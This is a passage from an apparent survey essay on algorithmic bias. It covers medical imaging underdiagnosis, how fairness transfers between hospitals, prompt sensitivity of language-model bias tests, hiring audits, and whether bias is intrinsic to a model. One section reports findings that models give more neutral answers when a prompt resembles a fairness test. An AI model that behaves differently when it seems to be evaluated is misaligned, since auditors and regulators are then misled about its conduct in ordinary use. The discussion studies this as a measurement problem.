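Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning*, replied that a single cut-off will produce this pattern whenever groups differ in age and health. In the Stanford collection, 7% of white women over 40 had the label "no finding", compared with 21% of Black women under 40. A model that has learned such differences will give younger women higher "no finding" scores, so more of those who are ill will pass the cut-off. The factor p/(1 − p) in the earlier formula for the false positive rate is 0.075 for a base rate of 7% and 0.266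 for 21%, so with equal predictive values and true positive rates, the younger group's false positive rate would be 3.5 times as high.

Their other objection concerns the labels. If doctors miss disease more often in some groups, both the training data and the test data will list ill people in those groups as healthy. Suppose 400 people in a group of 1,000 are ill, but doctors have recorded only 300 of them as ill. The table compares a model that has learned to repeat the doctors' mistakes with one that makes no mistakes.

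| | Model that copies the doctors | Model that is always right |
|---|---|---|
| Missed illness, judged by the records | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| False alarms, judged by the records | 0 of 700 | 100 of 700 = 14% |
| Missed illness in fact | 100 of 400 = 25% | 0 of 400 |

An auditor who relied on the records would find bias in the perfect model and none in the biased one. The labels were also unreliable because software had extracted them from radiologists' written reports. When researchers compared some of the Stanford labels with radiologists' own judgements, the labels for "no finding" scored only 0.76 on a common measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1.

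Bernhardt and colleagues argue that the study can't separate a fault in the models from a fault in the data, without claiming that the models are fair. Of their two objections, differences in age and health explain the published results better than missed diagnoses in the records do. Missed diagnoses would make an accurate model appear to raise more false alarms in underserved groups, as in the table, but Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues mostly found fewer.

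The three critics and a fourth researcher later tested that explanation in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023). They used the Boston and Stanford collections, with about 43,000 patients in each, and redrew the test sets to correct for differences between racial groups in number of patients, age and rates of disease. The disparities in true and false positive rates shrank but did not disappear, so part of the gap came from who was in the test data. The rest could come from wrong labels, which redrawing the sample doesn't correct, from unrecorded differences between patients, or from the models.

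### Does fairness carry over between hospitals?

A hospital that buys a model usually has test results from somewhere else. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined how well such results hold at other hospitals. They trained 3,456 models on the Boston X-rays, varying the condition to detect, the patient attribute, the training method and the technical settings. They tested the models on X-ray collections from other hospitals, including ones in Spain and Vietnam.

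The models with the smallest gaps in Boston did not always have the smallest gaps elsewhere. When the condition was fluid around the lungs and the attribute was age, the correlation between gaps in Boston and gaps elsewhere was 0.98. For collapsed lungs and the combination of sex and race, it was −0.50, so the models that looked fairest in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Of the 16 combinations of condition and attribute tested, five had negative correlations and three had weak positive ones (below 0.5). Overall accuracy was much more predictable, and models that did well in Boston consistently did well in other places.

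Choosing the model that was fairest on the developer's figures would therefore have helped a buyer in about half of these cases, but in nearly a third, another model might have been a better choice. The evidence on race is limited despite the number of models, because only one of the other five X-ray collections, Stanford's, records race.

The two-city example optimistically assumed that the scores stay calibrated when the model moves. *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models* (2022) describes tests of models that predict patients' deaths, trained at one hospital and used at another. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means that the predictions are too extreme. The median slope was 0.85. For models from the hospital with the most patients, the slope typically fell by 0.31 when they were used at another hospital. Measures of disparity between groups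 also varied widely from hospital to hospital.

A system's overall error rate can also change drastically between datasets. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* (2019) cites a system for detecting abnormal chest X-rays whose false positive rate, at a fixed cut-off, ranged from zero to 43% across five datasets. If the overall rate can vary that much, there is little reason to expect the difference between two groups to stay the same.

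### Faults that do not depend on the mix of people

Some disparities do recur. Yang and colleagues found gaps by age, sex and race for every condition they studied in the Boston data, as large as 30 points between age groups. These disparities persist in newer and more capable models. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) reports a difference of about 20 points in missed illness between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40, also in the Boston data.

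As in the example of the twenty colleges, repetition alone doesn't show that the model is at fault. Young people are healthier than old people at almost any hospital, so a gap that results from this difference will recur almost everywhere.

Comparing different models on the same patients is more informative. When Yang and colleagues trained models in the usual way to detect an enlarged heart, the rate of missed cases differed by 20 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Other training methods closed this gap with about the same overall accuracy, so it was avoidable with the same patients and images. Results were similar for accuracy in the worst-off group. Closing gaps had drawbacks in some tasks, though. For "no finding", models with more equal error rates had less equal calibration, as expected from the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues.

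An avoidable gap is not quite the same as a model that serves one group worse than it could. Suppose that half of the 300 tenants in group B who score 0.4 have a risk of 10% and the other half a risk of 70%, and that their records contain enough information to tell them apart. The model has failed to use that information, but its scores are still calibrated because the average risk of the 300 is 40%. A better model would give the low-risk half a score of 0.1 and flag the other half.

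| Group B in city 1 | Existing model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Tenants who fall behind but are not flagged | 140 | 35 |
| Tenants who keep up but are flagged | 150 | 195 |
| All mistakes | 290 | 230 |
| False positive rate | 29.4% | 38.2% |

The better model makes 60 fewer mistakes per 1,000 tenants in group B. It would also make 60 fewer mistakes in city 2, where the gap in false positive rates is reversed, because 300 members of group B score 0.4 there as well. In a city where nobody in group B had such a record, the two models would do equally well and the existing model's fault would be hidden, but the existing model would not make fewer mistakes on average in any city.

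The better model also has a higher false positive rate for group B, which widens the gap with group A in city 1 from 21 points to 30. An auditor who looked only at that gap would prefer the model that makes worse use of the information about group B.

Correcting for differences between groups can also hide a fault of this kind. If a speech recogniser transcribes a certain accent badly, an auditor who compares only people who sound alike will find no gap between groups, because everyone with that accent gets an equally bad transcript. But the groups' different ways of speaking don't explain the errors, since another recogniser could handle the accent. Pfohl and colleagues make the general point that under covariate shift, even an arbitrarily bad model shows no gap among people with the same records, provided it doesn't use group membership. A gap that vanishes after such a correction may therefore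 come from the structure of the population or from a model that fits some people badly.

The census experiment by Pfohl and colleagues contains a likely example. The smallest group in the income task, which combined Native Americans and Pacific Islanders, had 8,910 members out of about 950,000. Scores from the shared model meant something different for this group than for others. Adding group membership as an input didn't help, but training a separate model for the group did. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the shared model was trained on too few of the group's members.

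If an alternative model does better for a group on the same people, the existing model has a fault. If no alternative does better, the existing model may be as good as the records allow, or the developers may not have tried hard enough. This kind of comparison can't distinguish between those two explanations, because nobody knows what the best possible model would achieve on real data.

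## Do language models have biases that persist when the question is put differently?

The comparisons so far have been between different people, so part of any gap could come from differences between the groups. With a system that reads text, an auditor can avoid this problem by submitting the same CV twice, once under a man's name and once under a woman's, and comparing the answers. Neither base rates nor the mix of people can explain a difference in this kind of matched-input test, because the two records are identical.

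A language model's answer can depend on how the question is worded. The college's dropout software accepts only a student's record, but a language model calculates probabilities for the next word from all the text it has received, including the instructions, the order of the answer options and any earlier sentences as well as the CV. In the notation D(f, c, A, Y, P, m), all of this belongs to c, and an auditor can ask the same question in many ways. Small changes can greatly affect the answers. Lin (2027) recounts in *From Prompts to Constructs* that GPT models once seemed to share human moral preferences, such as saving more lives, but many of these preferences reversed when other researchers changed the labels of the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)".

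### An irrelevant sentence

Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, tested whether a gender stereotype survives the addition of an irrelevant sentence. They had five language models fill in the blank in 360 sentences such as "The mechanic called to inform the customer that BLANK had completed the repair." The blank refers to the mechanic, whose gender is unknown, and the models had to choose between a feminine and a masculine pronoun, such as "she" and "he". In some runs, a preceding sentence about the same two people used a pronoun for the customer (for instance, saying that *her* car would be ready in the morning), which is no evidence of the mechanic's gender.

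For 279 of the sentences, the researchers had people's ratings of how feminine each role seems. When the sentence stood alone, four of the five models chose "she" more often for roles rated as more feminine. Google's Gemma showed no such correlation. With the extra sentence in front, the correlation disappeared in three of the four models, and Llama kept a weaker one only when the extra pronoun was masculine. In most models, the customer's pronoun predicted the choice better than anything else the researchers measured, because the models tended to repeat it. Openings without a pronoun, such as "The sky is blue", usually changed the choices less.

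A model that repeats the earlier pronoun almost every time may still associate mechanics with men, but its choices hardly vary from role to role, so no correlation with the role can appear. The result therefore shows that tests on isolated sentences poorly predict what these models do in running text, not that the models are free of stereotypes. Even for isolated sentences, the order of the two options generally predicted the answer better than the stereotype did.

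Kumar and colleagues also tested whether the extra pronoun merely shifts a fixed bias up or down. If a model had one fixed chance of choosing "she" for the mechanic, another for the customer, and a general habit of repeating the last pronoun, an auditor could measure that habit once and correct for it everywhere. The researchers took pairs of sentences, one with a pronoun for the mechanic and one with a pronoun for the customer, and presented each pair in both orders. They called the dependence on context irreducible if the rate at which the two pronouns matched differed between the orders by more than changes in how often each pronoun was "she" could explain.

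In an invented extreme case, a model always repeats the earlier pronoun when it fills in the mechanic's, and always picks the opposite one when it fills in the customer's. If half of the earlier pronouns are "she", half of the model's choices will be "she" in either order. Yet the pronouns will always match when the mechanic's comes second and never match when the customer's does. A fixed chance of "she" combined with a general tendency to repeat or switch pronouns can't describe this model. If a model instead repeated every pronoun, the pronouns would match in both orders, and its dependence on context would be reducible.

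Of 180 sentence pairs, the share with irreducible dependence was 19% for Qwen, 22% for Llama, 27% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, 39% for Gemma and 52% for Phi-4. Kumar and colleagues conclude that in these cases the bias is not a stable quantity but something the model constructs anew in each context, which is more than their test shows. The model in the invented example follows a stable rule and its parameters never change, yet one number per sentence cannot summarise its behaviour.

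There are other reasons for caution. For gpt-oss-20b, more than a quarter of the pairs met the criterion when "he" was listed before "she", but only 3% did when the order was reversed. All five models are small, with fewer than 25 billion parameters. When the researchers asked them directly which of the two people the blank referred to, their accuracy ranged from 45% to 74%, and guessing would give 50%. Some of the apparent bias may therefore come from misidentifying that person.

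### Choosing an option or answering freely

Researchers can also keep the question the same and change the form of the answer. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber, 2026) does this with 360 questions about gender from BBQ, the stereotype test whose rankings resemble those of reasoning tests. Three open models received each question as a multiple-choice question, as a statement to agree or disagree with on a scale, and as an open-ended question. Each question comes with a passage, and in half of the questions the passage gives no basis for an answer, so the model should reply that nobody can tell.

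For those ambiguous questions, the bias score is the percentage of all answers that fit the stereotype minus the percentage that go against it. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other two.

| Model and format | Bias score | Answers that name someone | Share of these that fit the stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, multiple choice | 16.4 | 36.5% | 72% |
| Mistral 7B, open | 1.4 | 2.5% | 78% |
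| Llama 8B, multiple choice | 15.7 | 49.9% | 66% |
| Llama 8B, open | 7.9 | 19.2% | 71% |
| Gemma 12B, multiple choice | 10.8 | 21.0% | 76% |
| Gemma 12B, open | 9.2 | 33.7% | 64% |

Mistral has the highest score in the multiple-choice format and the lowest in the open one, while Gemma's rank moves in the opposite direction. Mistral's score fell because it rarely named anyone when the question was open. When it did, in roughly 90 answers, it followed the stereotype about as often as it had in the multiple-choice format. People who ask Mistral open questions will therefore get fewer stereotyped answers, but a company that builds a multiple-choice form around the same model will get more of them.

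The agreement scale produced scores close to zero for all three models, between −0.1 and 2.8. The models often agreed strongly with stereotyped statements and equally strongly with statements that contradict the stereotype, so the two cancelled out. The order of the options also affected scores. On multiple-choice questions about "the man" and "the woman", Mistral scored 7.4 with one order and 30.7 with another.

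The measurement has weak points. Another language model sorted the free-text answers into categories and counted refusals and vague replies as "cannot tell". Rating statements on a scale also differs slightly from choosing between options, since a model can agree with two statements but can't choose two options. Results from three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters can show that the format may reverse a ranking, but not how often it would do so among larger models.

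### Questions that look like a test

Wording may also matter because it resembles the wording of bias tests, which are common online and so probably in the training data. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, gave six open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, short texts about a person with some physical feature, such as long hair or a moustache. They varied whether the text mentioned gender and whether it contained an instruction. For example, the instruction in one version was to give the *word* that comes to mind, and in another to give the *gendered pronoun*. They compared the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they".

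They measured the change by adding up the absolute differences between the probabilities and halving the total. If "he", "she" and "they" go from 60%, 20% and 20% to 20%, 20% and 60%, the result is (0.4 + 0 + 0.4)/2 = 0.4, so 40% of the probability has moved. The average was about 0.5 in most of the models. Mentioning gender generally had more effect than adding an instruction, except in Llama 3.1, which reacted little to the mention of gender.

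When a prompt looked more like a bias test, models were consistently less likely to use "he" and more likely to use "they". Gao and Kreiss also reran two published bias tests with prompts that made gender more prominent, and the bias scores shifted substantially and sometimes reversed. They suggest that models may have learned to give more neutral answers to text that resembles a fairness test, but they stress that ordinary statistical learning could produce this without the models being aware of a test.

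Part of the effect may arise because asking for a gendered pronoun is different from asking for a word, and a sensible respondent might well answer the two requests differently. Kumar and colleagues added a sentence that left the question unchanged, so their result is better evidence of instability. Still, developers and regulators mostly use tests that mention gender openly, and these results suggest that such tests can make a model look more neutral than it is in ordinary use.

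Gao and Kreiss also found larger shifts when they counted the words models produced than when they compared probabilities. If the chance of "he" falls from 52% to 48%, a model that always outputs the most likely word may switch from "he" every time to "they" every time.

### A trait or a habit of answering

Psychologists have long known that some people tick "agree" whatever the statement. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, tested 56 models for the same tendency, using questionnaires and tasks about personality and attitudes to risk. Their study shows how to separate a trait from a tendency to answer in a certain way, though it doesn't measure disparities between groups.

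The method needs statements worded in opposite directions. For example, a neuroticism scale includes "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool", which respondents rate from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). A worrier should agree with the first and disagree with the second, while someone who tends to pick high numbers will agree with both. The trait score is therefore 3, the midpoint, plus half the difference between the answers (first minus second), and the response tendency is the average of the answers minus 3.

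| Respondent | "I worry about things" | "I keep my cool" | Trait | Response tendency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 3 | +2 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 3 | −2 |

With only the first statement, A and B would score as equally neurotic and C as very calm. With both statements, B and C get the same middling score for neuroticism, but B tends to agree with statements and C tends to disagree.

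Meyer and colleagues gave language models a 300-item personality questionnaire that 20,993 people had also taken. People who agreed more with statements describing a trait agreed less with statements describing its opposite, with correlations from −0.69 to −0.82 across the five traits. Models that agreed more with one kind of statement also tended to agree more with the other, with correlations from 0.61 to 0.81. If traits are independent of response tendencies, meaning tendencies to answer a certain way regardless of content, then response tendencies account for (1 + ρ)/2 of the variation between respondents, where ρ is the correlation. For neuroticism, ρ was 0.68 in the models and −0.82 in people, so the share was 84% in the models and 9% in people. Across all five traits, it was 81% to 90% in the models and 9% to 16% in people.

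The same pattern appeared in 29 scales and tasks, including choices between lotteries, where a model may favour option B whether or not B is the risky one. The more evenly a scale balanced items worded in opposite directions, the less consistent the models' answers looked, with a correlation of −0.95. A scale worded in one direction can therefore seem very reliable because its items keep picking up the models' same answering habit.

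These percentages describe differences *between* models. They don't mean that 81% to 90% of any one model's answers come from response tendencies, and they would not reflect a trait that all the models shared to the same degree. Each model's response tendencies were also fairly stable across similar questionnaires, so the model's way of answering persisted rather than the trait named on the questionnaire.

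This study also has the broadest test of leading commercial models. Ten of its 56 models were proprietary, including Claude and GPT-5.4 models queried in April and May 2026. The proprietary models' average response tendency was about half that of the open models (0.23 versus 0.48) but well above the average person's (0.09). Size made little difference among the open models, which had between 1 and 70 billion parameters.

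### Evidence that something stays the same

The best evidence for stable differences between models comes from a design that first removes response tendencies. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten open models, the largest with 235 billion parameters, rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales. The scales included how positive a word is, how moral it is, and how strongly people associate it with men or women. Each model rated every word five times on each scale, producing 74.9 million ratings.

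They split each rating into parts:

rating = overall average + word + model + model's own view of the word + noise.

Suppose the models rate "engineer" 2 points above the overall average for all words, and one model rates every word half a point higher than the others. We would expect that model to rate "engineer" 2.5 points above the overall average. If it consistently rates it 4 points above, the remaining 1.5 points are specific to how it rates that word. Repeating the question separates this difference from noise, and rating many words separates it from the model's general tendency to give high ratings.

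On average, 16.9% of the variation came from individual models' peculiarities in rating particular words. The figure ranged from 4.8% for how positive a word is to 34.0% for associations with men or women. It was below 0.033% in data simulated without such peculiarities. A model's peculiarities on one scale were also easier to predict from its own peculiarities on the other scales than from other models' peculiarities.

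The 34% doesn't measure gender bias, because if all ten models associated engineers with men equally strongly, that stereotype would count as part of the word's shared rating and add nothing to the models' individual views. Each scale had only one set of instructions, so the study shows that the ratings are stable when the question is repeated, but doesn't test whether they are stable when it is reworded. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the ratings would hold in a different context, and cite the pronoun experiments as a reason to doubt it.

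In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, under different instructions. They measured four tendencies: choosing red things over blue, avoiding risk, seeking company, and answering without knowing the answer. Each model took the tests with no added instructions and then with seven instructions that ranged from a strong push one way to a strong push the other.

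Without instructions, the models differed clearly. On a scale where about −3 means reckless and +3 means very cautious, Llama 3.2 scored −2.8 and a small DeepSeek model scored +1.1. But the instructions usually worked. In 37 of the 48 combinations of model and tendency, the correlation between the instructed level and the measured level was at least 0.9. A few models responded weakly, such as a Nemotron model that barely changed when told to be more or less sociable.

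The researchers also checked whether such tendencies help predict performance on unrelated tests. They rated how much success on each question depended on caution, sociability or admitting ignorance, and added these ratings to a forecast of which questions a model would get right. On tests not used to build the forecast, its accuracy rose by 0.019 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It rose for ten of the twelve models, so the gain, though small, is probably real.

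None of the four tendencies is a disparity between groups of people, but the results suggest that a model's default can differ from other models' defaults and still change when the model is instructed otherwise. If the same is true of disparities, an audit of a model without an operator's instructions may be a poor guide to how the operator's product behaves.

### Matched CVs

Hiring audits bring these questions back to groups of people. They also deal neatly with response tendencies. A model that likes to answer "yes" will tend to do so for both versions of a CV, so the habit drops out of the difference. (If it says "yes" to almost everyone, though, there is little room left for a gap to appear.)

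In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models whether to invite applicants to a phone interview. They built 24,024 pairs of profiles, identical except that one had a name common among white Americans and the other a name common among Black Americans. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, invited only the white-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443. The gap is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.1 percentage points, somewhat more than the 1.6 points an earlier field experiment found within large American employers.

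Nine of the 13 later models favoured Black names, by up to 3 points, and the other four showed no clear gap. Results by sex were similar. GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.9 points, and most later models favoured women. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or sex.

Every model received the same profiles and the same prompt, so the differences between their gaps must come from the models. This is stronger evidence than most audits can offer, but Gao and colleagues used only one prompt, so their results don't show that any particular gap would persist with a different one.

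In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 CVs, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models estimated a salary for every version, first as an ordinary recruiter working under time pressure and then as a senior expert with fairness training. All five models gave the men's versions a higher average estimate in both roles, by 1.0% to 2.8%, and the same was true within every racial group.

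The gap therefore stayed in the same direction when the role changed, but the senior role widened it in some models and narrowed it in others. The result also held under 48 ways of analysing the data, though these varied choices such as whether to exclude very high salaries, not how the question was asked.

The "identical" CVs had the same work history, education and skills, but the men's versions used words such as "decisive" and the women's used words such as "empathetic". In a further experiment with 300 CVs and four models, Keita and colleagues separated these descriptions from the name, title and pronouns. Masculine descriptions raised the salary estimate in every model and both roles. When the descriptions were the same, a man's name, title and pronouns raised it in three of the four models for the ordinary recruiter, but in only one for the senior expert. So the gap that persisted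 everywhere reflected the descriptions combined with the name, title and pronouns, and the part due to the applicant's apparent sex was less robust.

The two audits' results on sex seem to conflict. No model from 2024 or later significantly favoured men in the interview decisions, yet GPT-4o-mini, also from 2024, suggested salaries averaging $899 higher for men's CVs when playing an ordinary recruiter. The descriptions in the CVs may explain some of this. The type of output may also matter, since a model could invite women to interview more often and still suggest lower pay for them. Keita and colleagues found differences even among their own three outputs. The models' lists of suitable jobs leaned only slightly towards management for men, while their written recommendations used noticeably warmer words for women. That difference largely followed the descriptions in the CVs.

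Bias can also depend on the wording of the job advertisement in the prompt. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes tests of six open models acting as recruiters. Assertive, competitive wording in an advertisement lowered the scores of female candidates, while wording about cooperation and care partly reversed this penalty. Wording that hinted at excluding outsiders lowered the scores of non-white candidates. The effects appeared mainly when labels stated the candidate's group outright, so they may be weaker with real CVs, where the group usually has to be inferred.

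According to the summary by Keita and colleagues, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* that simple instructions not to discriminate failed once the prompt contained realistic context. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates, a gap that an auditor who tested only the bare prompt would have missed.

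As an alternative to better instructions, Karvonen and Marks used interpretability, the study of a model's internal calculations. Changing those calculations can also help locate the cause of a gap. If one change closes the gap under many different prompts, and the model otherwise works as before, then the gap probably depended on something that happens inside the model under all of those prompts. If the gap remains, the result is harder to interpret, because the researchers might have changed the wrong part.

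Most of the evidence on rewording comes from small open models or from commercial models that newer ones have replaced. Tests of GPT-5.4 models and their contemporaries suggest that more capable models have weaker response tendencies, but this finding concerns personality and risk. At least one hiring audit found no clear gap in such models, using a single prompt. Neither finding shows whether disparities in the leading models of late 2026 persist when someone rewords the question.

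### Bias in word representations

Language model researchers use "intrinsic bias" as a technical term. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) explains that intrinsic bias lies in a model's internal representations, while extrinsic bias appears in its outputs when people use it for a task. This distinction is about where researchers look for bias, so it doesn't settle whether the bias is intrinsic in the philosophical sense.

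A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar lists. A common test checks whether career words are closer to "he" and "him" than to "she" and "her", and whether family words show the reverse. The score is the average difference in closeness between the two sets of words, divided by the standard deviation across all the words. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* reports large values, from 1.01 to 1.45, on a test of this type. Even though such a test measures representations inside the model, its result depends on which words the researchers choose.

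Bias scores have often been poor predictors of what a model does in use. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) reviews the evidence and finds it mixed. In early studies of fixed word lists, making the representations less biased did not reliably make the results fairer. Some later studies found weak or negligible correlations between the scores and the behaviour of models trained further for a particular task. Others found stronger links when people used a model through prompts or had it summarise text.

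Some of the disagreement may come from comparing very different measures, such as a score for how close "nurse" lies to "she" and a gap in salary estimates. A low correlation between these needn't mean that the representation has no influence on the estimates. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) measured bias in the same way before and after prompting, and found that biases in the original model can carry over to prompted tasks. This makes it more plausible that some disparities in use originate inside the model. An auditor still can't infer the size or even the direction of a hiring gap from the word representations alone.

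## Can bias be an intrinsic property of a model?

An audit of the same trained model can give a different result when the people tested, the error measure or the wording of a prompt changes. One explanation is that the bias was in the model all along and some tests failed to detect it. Another is that the model on its own never had a bias. Philosophers have a test that helps decide between such claims.

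### The duplicate test

The philosopher David Lewis proposed in 1983 that perfect duplicates share all their intrinsic properties but can differ in their extrinsic properties if their surroundings differ. If a coin is in someone's pocket, a perfect copy of it has the same mass and shape but may be somewhere else.

Perfect duplicates of coins are imaginary, but software companies routinely sell perfect duplicates of their products. Two cities bought copies of the same rent model. Both copies gave any given record the same score, yet the gap in false positive rates disadvantaged group B in one city and group A in the other. By the duplicate test, the mapping from records to scores is therefore intrinsic to the model, but the gap is not.

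A formula shows why. The gap in false positive rates between groups B and A is

D = Σ f(x) × [w_B(x) − w_A(x)],

where the sum runs over every possible record x. The term f(x) is 1 if the system flags that record and 0 if it doesn't, and w_B(x) is the share of group B's members without the outcome who have that record. The model and its cut-off determine f, and the population determines the weights. In the first city D is 0.21. In the second city f is the same, but the weights are swapped and D is −0.21.

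A gap can also disappear without any change to the model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Xanthippe, who became a widow when Socrates died, although his death did not in itself change her. Similarly, if better-off tenants from group B moved to the first city, its gap would shrink, and a vendor could truthfully report a fairer result without having improved the product.

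The test has to cover possible duplicates as well as actual ones. Presumably no man has a mass of 500 kg, so no two actual duplicates differ in whether they are popular men of that mass. Being such a man is still extrinsic, because popularity depends on other people. Likewise, a gap found at all twenty colleges using a model may still be extrinsic, because a copy of the model at some other possible college might show no gap.

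Even the mapping is intrinsic only if "the model" means the trained function. If it means the file of parameters, the mapping also depends on the software that runs the file. Zhang and Chu's experiment with numerical formats showed that the same parameters can give different answers when a computer rounds numbers differently.

### A gap on a fixed list of people

One objection is that the college's auditor could save the records of the 2,000 students, with each student's group and outcome, and run every copy of the dropout software on that file. Every copy would show a 16-point gap wherever it was, so producing that gap on this file passes the duplicate test.

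One reply is that this property is partly about the file. Lewis also said that a statement about a thing's intrinsic properties is entirely about that thing, and according to the encyclopedia, this standard and the duplicate test can give different results. For example, if numbers exist necessarily, then every duplicate of a chair shares the property of existing alongside numbers, but that property doesn't seem to be about the chair. The reply is not very convincing here, because the file could be just a way of describing the mapping. Similarly, we describe a stone's mass by comparing it with a kilogram, without concluding that the mass is partly about the kilogram.

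It is better to accept that a model's gap on a given file is intrinsic and ask why that file matters. Suppose an auditor fills a file with tenants who keep up with their rent, chosen so that a rent model gives every member of group B a score of 0.7 and flags them, and gives every member of group A a score of 0.1 and passes them. The model has a gap of 100 percentage points against group B on this file. If the auditor swaps the group labels, the gap is 100 points against group A. An auditor could build such files for any model that flags some records, passes others and doesn't use group membership. All of these gaps are equally intrinsic, so being intrinsic can't be what makes one of them a bias.

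An auditor might prefer one file because it resembles the people the system will judge, but that reason depends on where the system is used, which is not a property of the system itself.

Matched pairs offer a different reason. If two CVs differ only in the applicant's name, many people would say that the model should treat them alike, whoever else applies. Let d(x) be the salary that a model suggests for CV x under a man's name, minus the salary it suggests under a woman's name. The average gap for a set of applicants is

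D = Σ w(x) × d(x),

where w(x) is the share of applicants with CV x. Unlike the weights in the formula for false positives, these are never negative, and they add up to 1. The average must therefore lie between the smallest and largest values of d(x). If the man's version gets between $500 and $1,500 more for every possible CV, then no mix of applicants can reverse the gap or bring it below $500.

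The best candidate for an intrinsic disparity is a gap d(x) that has the same sign for every CV x, but this condition is hard to meet. If d(x) is positive for some CVs and negative for others, the direction of the average gap depends on who applies. With a language model, the gap would also have to keep its direction under every reasonable prompt, and the hiring audits tested only one or two prompts.

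### Where a bias comes from

Much of the public argument has instead been about what causes biased results. In 2020, a tool for sharpening blurred photographs turned a recognisable picture of Barack Obama into one of a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied that such systems are biased when their data are biased, and that the same system would make everyone look African if trained on photographs from Senegal. *Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2022) argues that algorithms themselves can also be biased.

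Stinson's simplest example is alphabetical order. School boards in the Toronto area used it in 2020 to assign children to online classes. They couldn't hire teachers fast enough, so classes at the end of the alphabet started two weeks late. Most of the children whose surnames began with Z were Chinese-Canadian. In the 2000 US census, 6.8% of people who identified as Asian or Pacific Islander had a surname beginning with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75% of white people. The school boards' data were accurate, so LeCun's remedy of better data would not have removed the disparity.

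The example shows that a rule can disadvantage a group even when the data has no faults, but not that the disadvantage is intrinsic to the rule. Stinson once supervised an exam where alphabetical sorting had put about 80 students with surnames starting with Z in one hall. All but one of them were Asian, but they had the same desks and lighting as everyone else, so the sorting did no harm. Stinson accepts that the task matters, and defines an algorithm as a set of rules for a specific task. The claim that "algorithms themselves" can be biased is therefore about which stage of a system's development or use introduces the bias, and doesn't imply that the rules would be biased in every use.

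Stinson also discusses k-means, a standard method for sorting data into clusters. It places k centres to minimise the total squared distance between each point and its nearest centre. In an invented example with two centres, the larger group has 100 people at position 0 and 100 at position 10, and the smaller group has 5 people at position 20. The method puts one centre at 0 and the other at about 10.5. Members of the smaller group are 9.5 from their nearest centre, while members of the larger group are on average 0.2 away.

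If the smaller group had 150 members instead of 5, however, it would get its own centre at 20, and the larger group would have to share one at 5. The rule is the same in both cases. It neglects small groups far from everyone else, and the data determine who is in them.

The British government's 2020 grading model is a stronger case. Final exams had been cancelled because of the pandemic, so the model adjusted teachers' grades to fit each school's past results. If a school had never had a student with the top grade, the model could not give that grade to anyone there, however good their work. This limit is a property of the model, because any copy would apply it to such a student regardless of who else was being graded. The limit fell hardest on poorer students because of which schools they attended in Britain, so that disparity was not a property of the model alone.

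A fault can also be intrinsic if its cause was external. A dent in a car door comes from a collision, but it is part of the door's shape, and a perfect copy of the door would have it too. If training on lopsided photographs made the sharpening tool tend to draw light skin, that tendency is now in its parameters and in every copy of them. LeCun may have been right about the cause, but the trained model could still have the fault.

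The same distinction applies to a well-known classification by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, which Stinson summarises. In 1996 they divided bias in computer systems into three types according to its source:

| Type | Source | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preexisting | Society or the designers, usually before the system exists | A designer's own prejudice |
| Technical | Limits of the technology or the way it represents a problem | A screen too small to show every option |
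| Emergent | A mismatch with users, usually after the design is finished | Written instructions for people who can't read |

Emergent bias in this sense is clearly extrinsic, because a copy of the system used by people who can read would not have it. Preexisting and technical bias may leave something in the software that every copy shares. But the types can be hard to tell apart. Stinson gives the example of Street Bump, a phone app that reported bumps in the road so a city could decide where to make repairs. It favoured wealthy areas because more people there had smartphones. That could be preexisting bias because the inequality came first, technical bias because the app needed a smartphone, or emergent bias because the users weren't the ones its designers expected.

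Poama and Fosch-Villaronga (2025), in *AI bias*, conclude that only emergent bias can be attributed to an artificial agent as such. But their example is a model that assesses surgeons from videos and may rely on lighting or camera angles instead of skill. Such reliance is in the parameters, so every copy has it. It therefore differs from emergent bias, a mismatch with users that a copy can lack. The paper excludes bias from flawed data because it comes from outside the agent, but this again confuses the cause of a property with whether the property is intrinsic.

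Some kinds of bias depend on the past by definition. Stinson cites Liao and Huebner's account, in which a thing counts as oppressive only if an oppressive system helped to produce it. Some automatic soap dispensers often fail to detect dark-skinned hands because they rely on reflected light. An identical dispenser that came about by chance would fail in the same way but wouldn't be oppressive in this sense.

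### Bias as departure from a norm

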